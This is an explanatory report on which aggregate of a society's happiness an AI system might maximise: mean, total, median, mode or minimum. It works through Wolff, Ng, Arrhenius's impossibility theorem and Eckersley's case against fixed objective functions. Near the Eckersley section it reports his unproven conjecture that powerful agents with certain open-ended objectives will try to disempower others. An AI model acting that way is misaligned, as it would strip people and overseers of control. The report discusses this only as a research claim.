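# Mean, median, mode or shape: what an AI system should maximise in a society's happiness

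## What it means to maximise a society's happiness

Maximising a society's happiness means choosing the available policy under which its members' happiness, taken together, is greatest. The idea belongs to utilitarianism, which Jeremy Bentham first set out clearly in 1789. In *Modern utilitarianism*, Broome describes it as the view that people should bring about as much good as they can. But a policy can help some people and hurt others, so its result is a list of happiness levels, one for each person. Maximising happiness then requires turning that list into a single number, or at least ranking it against the lists from other policies. The mean, the total, the median and the level of the worst-off person are all ways of doing this, and they can lead to different policies.

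Computer scientist Stephen Wolfram encountered this problem while thinking about the principles that AI systems should follow. In an interview with Byron Reese of Gigaom, in *Stephen Wolfram Q&A* (Wolfram, 2018), he imagined an election in which each person submits a program describing what they want to happen in the world. Society would then apply an "AI Constitution" to the millions of programs to work out the best course. He said that whoever writes the constitution faces questions from moral philosophy, such as whether to seek higher average happiness in the world or a minimum happiness of at least some given amount. Requiring a minimum rules out policies that fall below it but doesn't rank those that meet it. The closest rule that does rank them is to make the minimum as high as possible.

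In *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?*, Wolfram (2023) argues that people who share a physical environment cannot leave everything to separate AI systems with separate principles. Some decisions have to be collective, and collective decisions involve trade-offs. He asks what an AI should do when one choice might be really good for 99% of people and really bad for 1%, while another might be pretty good for 60% and pretty bad for 40%. He calls this a classic problem of political philosophy with no "right answer", and he does not expect AI to supply a new solution. In his view, AI systems can carry out a set of principles, but people have to come up with them.

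In Wolfram's case, maximising the mean or the median favours the first decision, while maximising the minimum favours the second. Wolfram gives no figures, so suppose that 100 people all start at 5 on a scale from 0 to 10, and that "really" means a change of four points and "pretty" a change of two. The first decision leaves 99 people at 9 and one at 1, for a mean of 8.92, a median of 9 and a minimum of 1. The second leaves 60 people at 7 and 40 at 3, for a mean of 5.4, a median of 7 and a minimum of 3.

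The median gives that result however badly the one person fares, because the person in the middle is always among the 99. The mean depends on the size of the loss. With the other figures held fixed, the second decision would have the higher mean if the one person lost more than 356 points, which is 89 times what each of the others gains. Nobody can lose that much on a scale that stops at 0, but arithmetic can't settle whether happiness has such a floor. The equal start also matters, because Wolfram describes gains and losses, whereas these rules use only people's final levels of happiness. If the one person who lost had started at 10 and fallen to 6, while the other 99 rose from 5 to 9, the first decision would have the higher minimum too. All of this holds whether or not Wolfram is right that no answer is the correct one.

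### The terms

Well-being is how well a person's life goes for that person. This report uses "happiness" to mean the same thing, except when discussing survey measures. The distribution of well-being in a society is the list of its members' levels of well-being, without names. Leaving out the names is already a moral choice, though a familiar one. Manski and Mullahy (2025) note in *Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation of Social Welfare?* that welfare economists usually assume a planner cares about the distribution and not about who has which level.

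An aggregation rule is a function that turns a distribution into one number or a ranking. Economists call it a social welfare function. Paul Samuelson, quoted by Manski and Mullahy, held in 1947 that society has to specify this function, and that economists may legitimately trace the consequences of a value judgement without sharing it. The wider field is social choice theory, which List (2013) describes in *Social choice theory* as a cluster of models and results about combining individual inputs, such as votes, preferences, judgements or welfare, into collective outputs. These inputs carry different information. A ballot, for example, shows which option a voter prefers, but not how well the voter's life would go under it.

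The happiness levels of *n* people, ordered from worst off to best off, are *w*₁ ≤ *w*₂ ≤ … ≤ *w*ₙ. The total is the sum of these levels, and the mean is the total divided by *n*. The median is the middle person's level, which among eleven people is *w*₆.

The median is the 50% quantile. The 10% quantile is the lowest level that at least 10% of people are at or below, and other quantiles are defined in the same way. Among eleven people, the 10% quantile is the level of the second-worst-off person, because the worst-off person makes up only about 9% of the population. The lowest quantile is the minimum, *w*₁. John Rawls argued in 1971 for making the worst-off member of society as well off as possible, and Manski and Mullahy treat his proposal as the limiting case of maximising a quantile.

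The mode is the level of happiness, or band of levels, that more people share than any other. It can fall anywhere in the range, including at the highest or lowest level.

How much a planner must know about happiness depends on the rule. On an ordinal scale, 8 is better than 6 and 6 is better than 3, but it is meaningless to say that the second gap is larger than the first. A cardinal scale also measures the size of differences. Health economists use a cardinal scale, the quality-adjusted life year, which sets being dead at 0 and perfect health at 1, and counts a gain from 0.2 to 0.4 as equal to a gain from 0.6 to 0.8. They use surveys to find the mean value that a population places on each state of health. In Britain, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence uses such valuations to assess new treatments before the National Health Service decides whether to fund them, so the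 choice of the mean already affects which patients get treated.

An interpersonal comparison is a judgement that one person's level of happiness, or gain in happiness, is greater than another's. Levels are easier to compare than gains. Someone may be confident that a prisoner in solitary confinement is worse off than a contented gardener but have no idea which of them would gain more from an extra hour of sunshine. A planner has to compare levels to find the median, because this requires putting people in order. Maximising the mean requires weighing one person's gain against another's loss, which takes a cardinal scale shared across people.

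### Eleven people, five policies

Suppose a society of eleven people can choose among five policies. Each person's well-being is scored from 0 to 10, and we assume for now that the scale is cardinal and means the same for everyone. The last column gives the standard deviation, which measures spread as the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. Bold marks the highest figure in each column, except the last, where it marks the lowest.

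| Policy | Levels, worst off to best off | Total | Mean | Median | Mode | Minimum | 10% quantile | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 3, 3, 3, 5, 6, 8, 9, 9, 10, 10 | **68** | **6.18** | 6 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2.98 |
| B | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 8, 8, 9, 9, 10, 10 | 56 | 5.09 | **8** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.34 |
| C | 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 9, 9, 9 | 47 | 4.27 | 3 | **9** | 1 | 1 | 3.05 |
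| D | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6, 6 | 53 | 4.82 | 5 | 4 | **4** | **4** | 0.83 |
| E | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 33 | 3.00 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | **0** |

A planner who maximises the mean chooses A, the median B, the mode C and the minimum D. A planner who minimises the spread chooses E. The example was designed to produce this result, so it shows that the rules can disagree but not how often they do in practice. The rules also partly agree. A and D rank in the top three on all five measures, whereas B, which has the highest median, ranks last on the mode, the minimum and the spread.

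The five highest scores are the same in A and B. Moving from A to B raises the sixth person's score from 6 to 8, while the five people below lose 14 points in total. The median therefore rises by two points and the mean falls by more than one.

Some comparisons can be settled without choosing among such rules. The weak Pareto condition holds that if everyone is better off under one policy than under another, the first policy is better. The strong Pareto condition requires only that at least one person is better off and nobody is worse off. Most welfare economists treat respect for Pareto improvements as indispensable. The weak condition is enough to rank D above E, since the worst-off people in D, at 4, are better off than anyone in E. A planner who cared only about spread would still choose E, leaving everyone worse off than in D.

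The strong condition covers more cases. If the person at 5 in policy A moves up to 6 and nothing else changes, the strong condition counts this as an improvement because somebody gains and nobody loses. The mean rises from 6.18 to 6.27. The median, mode and minimum stay the same, so a planner who looked at any one of them alone would have no reason to make the change.

Pareto conditions compare each person's level under one policy with the same person's level under another, but the table doesn't identify individuals. A planner who cares only about the distribution can instead compare policies rank by rank: the worst-off person under one with the worst-off person under the other, then the second-worst-off, and so on. On this test A is better than C, because its levels are higher at ten of the eleven ranks and equal at the ninth, even though C has the higher mode. The test cannot order A and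 B, because B is higher at the sixth rank and lower at the five below it. The Pareto conditions also cannot rank options when one person's gain is another's loss, as in Wolfram's case, where 99 people do better under the first decision and one person does better under the second.

The table also depends on the assumption about the scale. If only the order of the levels is meaningful, a planner may divide every level of 6 or below by ten and leave levels of 7 and above unchanged, because this keeps everyone in the same order. The mean of A becomes 4.38 and the mean of B becomes 4.93, so a planner who maximises the mean now chooses B. B still has the highest median and D the highest minimum, because both measures depend on a person's place in the order. C still has the highest mode, because people who shared a level still do.

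### Wolff's five tests

Average utilitarianism is the view that one should maximise average happiness. Jonathan Wolff's *Mean, Mode and Median Utilitarianism* (dated to 2007 in SAS-Space's 2025 list of his works) points out that "average" here has always meant the mean, although schoolchildren learn that the median and the mode are averages too. Wolff illustrates the difference with nineteen values that have a median of 4, a mode of 5 and a mean of 3.63 (the paper prints 3.36 because of an addition error).

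Wolff admits that he did not search very hard for exceptions, but economists give his observation some support. Manski and Mullahy report that utilitarian analysis in their field focuses in practice on the population mean, although health economists have occasionally proposed the median. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) finds that the median has also had much less attention than the mean in work on compensation, where economists estimate the sum of money that would offset a change in people's circumstances.

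Wolff collects five problems for the mean and checks whether the median or the mode handles them better. The first problem, collapse, arises when the population stays the same size. The mean is then the total divided by a constant, so the two rank every pair of policies alike, as they do in the table, and average utilitarianism leads to the same choices as total utilitarianism.

The mean and the total can rank policies differently when a policy changes how many people there are, and this creates the second problem, the elimination of the less happy. Killing the person at 2 in policy A raises the mean from 6.18 to 6.6 if nobody else's well-being changes. A planner could keep raising the mean this way until only the two people at 10 were left. The total, by contrast, falls whenever someone whose well-being is above zero dies.

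The remaining three problems apply to maximising the total as well as the mean. One is quantification, since both require cardinal comparisons of happiness between people, and Wolff knows of no method for making them that has convinced anyone but its inventor. Another is Robert Nozick's utility monsters, imagined beings so efficient at turning resources into happiness that society would maximise the total by giving them everything. In Wolff's version, each further unit of goods gives them more happiness than the last, so sharing with others would never increase the total.

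The fifth is victimisation, the sacrifice of some people for the benefit of others. The sum can favour a policy that requires torturing a few people if enough others gain enough to outweigh the victims' suffering. That suffering counts in full, whereas elimination raises the mean by removing unhappy people from the calculation.

The number of these tests a rule passes is a poor measure of its merit. Collapse is a complaint that a rule is redundant, not that it is wrong, and quantification is a difficulty about evidence. Elimination, utility monsters and victimisation are moral objections, and a grave failure on one of them could outweigh success on all the other tests. Wolff also drew up the list from familiar complaints about the mean, so it is better suited to finding where another rule improves on the mean than to finding faults that the mean lacks. For instance, it omits the strong Pareto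 condition, which the mean satisfies but the median and the mode do not. Wolff still judges the median no improvement on the mean, although it avoids three of his five problems.

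## The mean and the total

The total is *w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ, and the mean is that sum divided by *n*. If the population is fixed, dividing every total by the same *n* doesn't change their order, so an argument for or against one rule applies equally to the other.

The mean and the total both give a unit of well-being the same weight whoever receives it, so a rise from 2 to 3 counts as much as a rise from 9 to 10. In *Welfarism and Utilitarianism*, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng (1990) separates two claims behind this equal weighting. Welfarism holds that whether a consequence is good or bad depends ultimately only on how it affects individuals' well-being. Someone who maximises the minimum or the median can agree with that. Utilitarianism adds that individuals' well-being should be combined as an unweighted sum. John Harsanyi derived a weighted sum from axioms about rational preference, and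 Ng makes the weights equal by requiring that the rule treat everyone anonymously.

### Well-being and income

Giving equal weight to each unit of well-being can mean giving more weight to a poorer person's dollars. Suppose one person earns $64,000 and another $4,000, and that each person's well-being is the square root of their income in thousands of dollars. Their well-being is then 8 and 2, for a total of 10. If they split the money equally, each has $34,000 and a well-being of 5.83, and the total rises to 11.66. Moving just $1,000 from the richer person to the poorer one lowers the first person's well-being by 0.06 and raises the second's by 0.24. The transfer would raise the total as long as more than about $255 of the $1,000 arrived.

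The square root is only an illustration. Any curve that flattens as income rises favours an equal split, provided both people have the same curve and redistribution doesn't shrink the amount to be shared. If their curves differ, the result can reverse. Suppose a disability halves the well-being one person gets from any income. Maximising the total then gives that person $13,600 and the other $54,400. Maximising the total moves money to whoever gains most from the next dollar, who is often poor but need not be badly off in other ways.

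Ng regards equality of income as a means of raising total well-being. He suspects that people who also want equality of well-being have discounted the gains of the rich twice, once when converting money into well-being and again when adding the well-being up. That may be true of someone who confuses money with well-being, but it doesn't answer someone who distinguishes them and still thinks that a point of well-being matters more when it goes to a person at 2 than to a person at 8.

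### The case for adding up

The sum appeals partly because it gives everyone's happiness equal weight, regardless of their class, their rank or their distance from the middle of the distribution. It also appeals because it is separable, which means that the happiness of people unaffected by a choice makes no difference to how the options rank. Suppose one option would put two people at 2 and 9, while another would put them at 4 and 6. The first has the higher total by one point, whatever everyone else's level. Now add a third person whom the choice cannot affect. If that person is at 10, the first option has the higher median, 9 against 6. If that person is at 0, the second has the higher median, 4 against 2. A planner therefore needs to know the third person's level to maximise the median, but not to maximise the total.

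With the sum, one point gained also always offsets one point lost. For a planner who maximises the minimum, no gain to the other ten people in policy A could make up for a loss of 0.01 to the person at 2. Ng places utilitarianism between this view and its opposite, which maximises the level of the best-off person, and recommends it as a compromise to anyone drawn to both. This is a weak argument for the sum in particular, since many other rules lie between the same extremes, including those that give somewhat more weight to the worse off.

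### Monsters, victims and separate persons

When we maximise the total, one person's gain can offset an equal loss to someone else. This can favour giving everything to Nozick's utility monster, a being that gets far more well-being from goods than other people do. Suppose a society has ten units of goods, and that the monster's well-being is the square of the units it holds, while an ordinary person gets one point from a first unit. Giving the monster all ten units yields 100 points. Giving one of those units to an ordinary person instead yields 82, with 81 for the monster and one for the ordinary person.

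Utilitarians can reply that no known creature gains more from each successive unit of everything, and that people gain less happiness from each extra unit of income as their income rises. This answers the extreme example but not the milder one above, in which a planner gives someone less because of their disability.

A bolder reply accepts the result. Ng gives this reply when discussing a related case from Ronald Dworkin, who thought it absurd to impoverish some people to compensate others for their extreme disappointment that there is no life on Mars. Ng agrees that society shouldn't pay, but for utilitarian reasons. Payment would encourage claims of disappointment that nobody could verify. Disappointment, unlike a sudden loss of income, also doesn't make money more useful to the person who suffers it, and compensating it would do little for social cohesion. If none of these reasons applied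 and compensation raised total well-being, Ng would not find it absurd. On this view, people find the monster's claim outrageous because their intuitions come from a world in which such claims are usually false.

Even among ordinary people, maximising the total can favour victimising someone. If a thousand people each gain 0.01 points and one person falls from 9 to 0, the total rises by one. Ng's general answer is that critics mistake useful principles for ultimate values. People have good reason to uphold rights, since breaking them spreads fear and mistrust and invites further abuse. But these harms eventually reduce well-being, so a complete calculation of well-being over all time would not need a separate entry for rights. Counting these effects makes sacrifices that raise the total much rarer than the bare arithmetic suggests. But the objection describes a case where the figures already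 include every indirect effect, and Ng's answer can't show that the sacrifice is wrong in that case.

Rawls objected in 1971 that utilitarianism applies one person's way of weighing gains and losses to a whole society, and so fails to take seriously the distinction between persons. A person can sensibly endure an hour at the dentist to avoid years of toothache, because the one who suffers also benefits. But if a thousand people gain ten points between them and one victim loses nine, the total rises by one point even though nobody experiences that net gain.

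A utilitarian need not believe in a collective person who enjoys the total. Ng starts from the value his own happiness has for him, observes that other people also want theirs for its own sake, and concludes that each person's happiness is worth wanting. Adding up happiness then gives every separate person a claim. Other rules also impose uncompensated losses. Raising the minimum from 2 to 3, for example, may lower someone else's happiness by five points. So the separateness of persons does not by itself favour the minimum over the mean. It does raise a difficulty for any rule that looks only at the final distribution, because the person who loses can ask for a justification beyond the fact that their loss was counted. Utilitarians think that counting it at full weight is all the justification anyone could be owed.

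### When the number of people changes

Policies on health, housing, migration and climate affect who is born and how many people there are, so the mean and the total can rank them differently.

| Population | Total | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Ten people at 8 and ten at 2 | 100 | 5 |
| Ten people at 8 | 80 | 8 |
| A thousand people at 0.1 | 100 | 0.1 |

With a fixed population, a planner can subtract a point from everyone's score without changing any ranking. Here the populations differ in size, so subtracting a point would reverse the ranking by total, leaving the thousand people at −0.9 (a total of −900) and the ten people at 7 (a total of 70). Zero therefore has to represent a specific level of well-being. In *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, Arrhenius (2000) sets it at the well-being of a life that contains nothing good or bad for the person living it.

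The first two rows show the elimination problem again, since the mean is higher without the ten people at 2. Defenders of the mean can avoid the conclusion that killing them would be an improvement by averaging lifetime well-being over everyone who ever lives. A murder victim then still counts, and losing good years lowers both the victim's lifetime well-being and the mean. But a planner using this version would still prefer that the ten had never been born, although their lives are worth living and harm nobody. The planner would also need to know how happy the ancient Egyptians were to decide whether another child would raise or lower the average, so the mean is no longer separable.

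Maximising the mean gives worse results when happiness is below zero. If ten people live at −8 and ten more join them at −6, the mean rises from −8 to −7, while the total falls from −80 to −140. Arrhenius recalls that Derek Parfit, the philosopher who founded much of this field, rejected the mean because of a similar case in which tyrants promise to torture the next generation slightly less than the present one.

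Maximising the total avoids these results but ranks the third row above the second. Parfit generalised the problem in 1984 as the Repugnant Conclusion: for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, some much larger population would be better, even though its members' lives are barely worth living. The larger population can have a higher total because even a little happiness in each life adds up to more if there are enough lives.

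Rejecting the sum doesn't remove the problem, because another argument reaches the same conclusion without adding up happiness across different populations. Suppose Small is the ten people at 8, and Mixed is the same ten people at 8 plus another 990 at 0.02. By the Mere Addition Principle, Mixed seems no worse than Small, because nobody in Small loses anything and the new lives are worth living. Large contains a thousand people at 0.1. It has as many people as Mixed, a slightly higher total (100 against 99.8) and perfect equality, so it seems better than Mixed. It follows that Large is better than Small. Ng uses this kind of argument against philosophers who favour making existing people happier but are neutral about creating new happy people.

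### Compromises and critical levels

Some rules are meant to combine the strengths of the mean and the total. Ng formulated one that multiplies the mean by 1 + *k* + *k*² + … + *k*ⁿ⁻¹, where *n* is the number of people and *k* lies between 0 and 1. In a small population, each new person adds almost 1 to the multiplier, so the rule behaves like the total. In a large population, the multiplier approaches its limit of 1/(1 − *k*), so the rule behaves like the mean.

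Arrhenius tests it on one person with a well-being of 100, setting *k* at 0.9. Adding two people at 1 gives a mean of 34, a multiplier of 2.71 and a value of about 92. Adding one person at −1 gives a mean of 49.5, a multiplier of 1.9 and a value of about 94. The rule therefore ranks adding one life that is worse than nothing above adding two that are worth living. Arrhenius calls this the Sadistic Conclusion. The plain mean also leads to it. If ten people are at 8, adding one person at −1 leaves a mean of 7.18, while adding ten at 5 leaves 6.5.

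Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson changed the total instead. Their critical-level rule subtracts a fixed positive amount *c* from each person's well-being before adding up. In a fixed population of *n* people, this lowers every total by *nc*, so the ranking stays the same. The rule also keeps separability when the population changes. If *c* is 1, the ten people at 8 total 70 and the thousand at 0.1 total −900, so the rule avoids the Repugnant Conclusion.

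But lives between 0 and 1 now count against an outcome even though they are good for the people living them. Adding ten people at 0.5 changes the value by −5 and adding one person at −3 changes it by −4, so the rule favours adding the one bad life, which is the Sadistic Conclusion again. The rule also ranks ten people at 0.5, worth −5, below two people at 0.2, worth −1.6, although the larger group has a higher total, a higher mean and no one as badly off. Arrhenius notes that the philosopher Erik Carlson has doubted whether the Sadistic Conclusion is unacceptable, and a defender can say that adding the bad life is only the lesser of two evils. That defence assumes the claim in dispute, that adding a life worth living can be an evil when it harms nobody.

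### Arrhenius's impossibility theorem

Arrhenius proved that no formula can rank all possible populations by well-being alone and meet all six of the following requirements.

| Requirement | Meaning | A rule that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | If two populations are the same size and everyone in one is better off than anyone in the other, the first is better | Ranking all populations equal |
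| Addition | If adding some people who are worse off than the existing population is bad, adding more people who are worse off still is at least as bad | None that Arrhenius found in the literature |
| Minimal Non-Extreme Priority | For some number *n*, adding *n* very happy people and one person slightly below zero is at least as good as adding *n* + 1 people barely above zero | The minimum |
| No Repugnant Conclusion | Some very happy population is not worse than any population barely above zero | The total |
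| No Sadistic Conclusion | Adding people below zero is never better than adding people above zero | The mean, critical levels |
| No Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion | An equal population is never worse than an unequal one of the same size with a lower positive mean | A sum weighted towards the best off |

The proof goes through five populations in turn and ends back at the first. Let *a* < *b* < *c* < *d* be four levels barely above zero.

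1. Take a large population with everyone at *b*. It is at least as good as one of the same size in which some people are very happy and a crowd at *a* pulls the mean below *b*. Otherwise the Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion follows.
2. The very happy people with the crowd at *a* are at least as good as the same happy people with one person slightly below zero. Otherwise the Sadistic Conclusion follows.
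3. By Minimal Non-Extreme Priority, this is at least as good as a smaller group of very happy people with a few others at *d*.
4. The smaller happy group with a few people at *d* is at least as good as the same group with a large crowd at *c*.
5. By Dominance, the happy group with the crowd at *c* is better than the population at *b*, since the two are the same size and everyone in the first is above *b*.

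The population at *b* would therefore have to be better than itself. Step 4 is the hardest to see. Avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion lets Arrhenius choose a happy group that is at least as good as any population barely above zero. One such population has everyone at *d* and is as large as the happy group and the crowd at *c* combined. It is equal and has a higher mean than the combined group, so it is at least as good as the combined group. The happy group alone is therefore at least as good as the happy group with the crowd. If adding the few at *d* were worse than adding the crowd, it would also be worse than adding nobody. By the Addition requirement, adding the larger and worse-off crowd would then be at least as bad as adding the few, which contradicts the assumption.

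### Accepting the Repugnant Conclusion

Ng resolves the conflict by accepting the Repugnant Conclusion. He regards an unborn person as similar to an existing person with zero happiness, so creating someone at 5 is equivalent to raising someone from 0 to 5, if nobody else is affected. In his view, ideal morality requires maximising total happiness, but living people may favour themselves when their own interests are at stake. When a choice affects only people in the far future, he thinks they should use the total. This reduces what living people are required to do without changing how populations are ranked.

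Twenty-nine researchers, including Zuber, Venkatesh, Ng and Broome, published the joint statement *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* in *Utilitas* in 2021. They hold that a theory can be adequate without avoiding the conclusion. They add that the conclusion follows from many plausible principles, that this is no reason to doubt that ethics is coherent, and that other properties of a theory may be decisive. They do not endorse the conclusion or maximising total happiness, and they leave open whether avoiding the conclusion is desirable.

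The signatories disagree about the reasons. Some distrust the intuition, because people have a poor grasp of very large numbers and may picture a life barely worth living as a bad one. Others doubt that "a life worth living" has a clear meaning outside a particular context. Another argument in the statement is that rules meant to avoid the conclusion lead to a similar one when new people join an existing population. Maximising the mean is an example. Suppose a million people have lived at exactly 0. Adding ten people at 8 raises the mean to about 0.00008, while adding a thousand at 0.1 raises it to about 0.0001, so a planner maximising the mean would add the thousand. This comparison is better evidence for the statement's position than the number of signatures, since the statement is not a survey of the field. Parfit himself came to think late in life that an implausible conclusion was not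 enough reason to reject a strong argument.

Accepting the conclusion is not enough to make our intuitions consistent, however. Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, replaces the requirement to avoid it with a weaker one and still obtains an impossibility result. A defender of the total can reject the weaker requirement too, but must then accept another counterintuitive verdict.

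John Q (2023), in *Against the Repugnant Conclusion*, argues that utilitarianism is a political philosophy about how a community should distribute its resources, and that utility is a theoretical construct rather than a quantity in people's heads. On that view, adding up the happiness of merely possible people misuses the theory. But a community whose policies affect how many children are born still has to compare populations of different sizes.

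### Eckersley's argument about AI objectives

The computer scientist Peter Eckersley applied Arrhenius's theorem to machines in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*. Many AI systems choose actions using an objective function, which ranks outcomes by giving each one a score. Eckersley argues that if the outcomes include different populations, every such function must violate some strong ethical intuition. He concludes that systems making high-stakes decisions about human lives should not have objective functions in the strict sense. His examples include autonomous weapons, risk assessment in criminal justice and software that allocates doctors' time or laboratory tests. His informal summary states the Sadistic and Anti-Egalitarian Conclusions more strongly than the theorem warrants, but his argument needs only Arrhenius's versions.

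Eckersley argues that learning the objective from human feedback would not help, because the theorem applies to any complete ranking, however the system acquired it. A fixed exchange rate between the mean and the total would not help either, since the total would outweigh the mean in a large enough population. He considers it irresponsible for designers to choose one of the unwelcome conclusions while people disagree so much about which to accept.

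Eckersley proposes building uncertainty into the objective instead. One way is to assign probabilities to different rankings. Every complete ranking breaks at least one of three judgements: that Small is at least as good as Large, that Mixed is at least as good as Small, and that Large is better than Mixed. The probabilities of violating each judgement therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one of them must be a third or more. He shows that for a loop of *m* comparisons, at least one must be 1/*m* or more. Another way is to use a partial ranking, which leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked. He proves that at least two comparisons in the loop must then stay undecided, because if all but one were settled, transitivity would settle the last.

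Eckersley also conjectures that powerful agents whose objectives are open-ended and certain will almost always try to disempower others, and that agents with uncertain objectives will try to disempower only those that threaten a wide range of goals. He offers no proof of either.

The theorem's relevance to practice is less clear. It concerns all logically possible populations, whereas a system that divides a budget among a fixed group of patients never has to compare Small with Large. Zuber and colleagues point out that theories that imply the Repugnant Conclusion may agree with their rivals in every feasible choice. Eckersley argues that the same tensions already affect small decisions by bureaucracies, and a medical system that trades length of life against fertility does change the size of the population. But he describes no actual decision in which a system broke one of Arrhenius's requirements.

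Partial rankings have a theoretical difficulty too. The 2000 theorem assumes a complete ranking, but Arrhenius (1999), in *An Impossibility Theorem in Population Axiology with Weak Ordering Assumptions*, had already proved a similar result that allows gaps. Each of its five requirements means that certain pairs of populations must be ranked, and no ranking, complete or partial, can satisfy all five. Eckersley can answer that leaving a pair unranked is a smaller fault than ranking it wrongly. His system must still act when it faces an unranked pair, and the options he lists include asking a human, choosing at random and doing nothing. He considers none of them ideal. Doing nothing also affects which population results.

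## The median and other quantiles

Median utilitarianism is the view that one should maximise the happiness of the person in the middle of the distribution. Wolff finds some intuitive appeal in it. The mean can describe a family that couldn't exist, such as one with 1.9 children, whereas the median family is a real one. He suggests that people who want to make the average person as happy as possible, rather than make average happiness as high as possible, are already thinking of the median.

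The person in the middle can change with the policy, since whoever ranks sixth of eleven under one policy may rank second under another. For the median to be 8, at least six of the eleven people must be at 8 or above. Maximising the median therefore means finding the highest level that a majority can reach at the same time. For other quantiles, the group that must reach the level is a different size. It is ten of the eleven people for the 10% quantile and all eleven for the minimum.

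### Monsters and victims

A planner who maximises the median needs only ordinal comparisons, which Wolff considers far less daunting than measuring how much happier one person is than another. The planner also has no reason to feed a utility monster. However much happiness the monster gets from society's goods, it is only one person, and making it happier does not raise the median.

If more than half the population were monsters, maximising the median could still require taking everything from the rest. Wolff thinks this is the problem of victimisation, which can arise without monsters. Suppose a planner divides 66 units of goods among eleven people, and each person's well-being is the square root of what they receive. Equal shares of 6 give everyone a well-being of 2.45. To maximise the median, the planner gives 11 units each to six people, raising their well-being to 3.32, and nothing to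 the other five. Total well-being falls from 26.9 to 19.9. Since the eleven people are alike, the rule also gives no reason to choose one set of five victims over another.

Policy B has the same pattern. Five people are at 0 or 1, and the sixth is at 8. A planner who maximises the median doesn't consider how much the five lose or the sixth person gains compared with A. The planner would still choose B if the sixth person rose only from 6 to 6.01, or if the five fell to −100. The planner also ignores how far anyone is above the median. If everyone above 8 in B dropped to 8, the total would fall from 56 to 50, but the median would still be 8, so the planner would be indifferent to the change.

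The mean can justify sacrificing a few people too, but only if the gains to others exceed the losses. For this reason Wolff judges the median far worse than the mean on victimisation, and he concludes that it "deserves its neglect". He traces both its advantages and its faults to its insensitivity to everyone except the person in the middle. In mathematical finance, Bellini and Peri (2021), in *An axiomatization of Λ-quantiles*, call a similar property locality, meaning that changes entirely above or entirely below the chosen value do not affect it. They prove that, under mild assumptions, locality characterises a family of generalised quantiles. The insensitivity is therefore hard to remove without giving up quantiles.

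The median doesn't solve the elimination problem either. If the two worst-off people in policy A die and nobody else's well-being changes, the median of the remaining nine is 8, up from 6.

### Quantiles and the Pareto conditions

Every quantile satisfies the weak Pareto condition. Suppose all eleven people become better off but the median does not rise. At least six of them are then still at or below the old median, so they must have started below it. This is impossible because at most five of eleven people can be below the median. The same argument works at any other rank.

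Quantiles fail the strong condition because, when somebody gains and nobody loses, a quantile may stay the same, though it cannot fall. A planner who maximises the median will therefore never prefer the status quo to such a change, but may be indifferent between them.

A planner can break these ties by consulting further quantiles. Manski and Mullahy (2025) describe a sequential rule for doing so in *Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation of Health Policy?*, a health-focused version of their paper. Manski had proposed the rule for individual decisions in 1988. The planner lists quantiles in order, compares two policies on the first, and moves to the next only if they tie. If the list covers every rank, the rule satisfies the strong Pareto condition, because one person's gain raises the level at some rank and lowers it at none.

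However, the sequential rule does not protect the victims in policy B. B has a higher median than A, so a planner who compares medians first stops before reaching the ranks at which five people lose.

### When every group's median rises

Maximising the median in each part of a society can lower the median of the whole. Suppose a country has three regions with three people each.

| Region | Levels before | Levels after | Median before | Median after |
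|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 1, 9 | 2, 2, 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Second | 6, 6, 6 | 0, 7, 7 | 6 | 7 |
| Third | 3, 8, 8 | 3, 9, 9 | 8 | 9 |
| Whole country | 1, 1, 3, 6, 6, 6, 8, 8, 9 | 0, 2, 2, 2, 3, 7, 7, 9, 9 | 6 | 3 |

Each regional median rises by a point, but the national median falls from 6 to 3. In the first region the person at 9 drops to 2, and in the second someone drops from 6 to 0, but neither loss shows up in the regional medians. These two losses reduce the number of people at 6 or above from six to four, which is no longer a majority of the nine.

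Unlike the national median, the national mean must rise if every regional mean rises and the regions keep the same number of people, because it is the average of the regional means, weighted by population. In this example, the mean falls from 3.67 to 2 in the first region and from 6 to 4.67 in the second, and the national mean falls from 5.33 to 4.56. A central government that wants a high national mean can therefore tell each region to raise its own mean, but telling each region to raise its own median may lower the national median.

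A health economist may have one set of data on the states of health that a treatment leads to and another on how people value those states. To find the overall mean, the economist can take the mean value of each state and average these means across patients. Manski and Mullahy point out that this method doesn't generally work for quantiles. The median of the medians may not be the overall median, so the economist has to work with the full distribution.

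### The median level and the median gain

A claim that a policy "helps the median person" can mean that the median level of happiness rises or that the median change in happiness is positive. Suppose three people are at 1, 5 and 9, and a policy moves them to 10, 4 and 8 respectively. The median level rises from 5 to 8, but the individual changes are +9, −1 and −1, so the median change is −1 and two of the three people are worse off. With the mean, the two measures always agree, because the change in the mean level equals the mean of the individual changes, which is about 2.33 here.

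Median utilitarianism compares policies by the median level of happiness under each. Manski and Mullahy likewise compare the quantiles of the distribution under one policy with those under another, and they note that clinical researchers often do the same, for instance by comparing median survival times in two groups of patients. Using the median gain requires more information, because the planner has to know how each person would fare under both policies and compare one person's gain with another's.

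The median of individual gains can also fail to rank policies. Suppose three people have happiness levels of 1, 2 and 3 under a first policy, 2, 3 and 1 under a second, and 3, 1 and 2 under a third. Moving from the first policy to the second raises two people by one point each and lowers the third person by two, so the median gain is +1. The same is true of moving from the second to the third, and from the third back to the first. A planner who followed the median gain would keep cycling through the policies, although all three have the same distribution of happiness and so the same median level.

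### Quantiles in health policy

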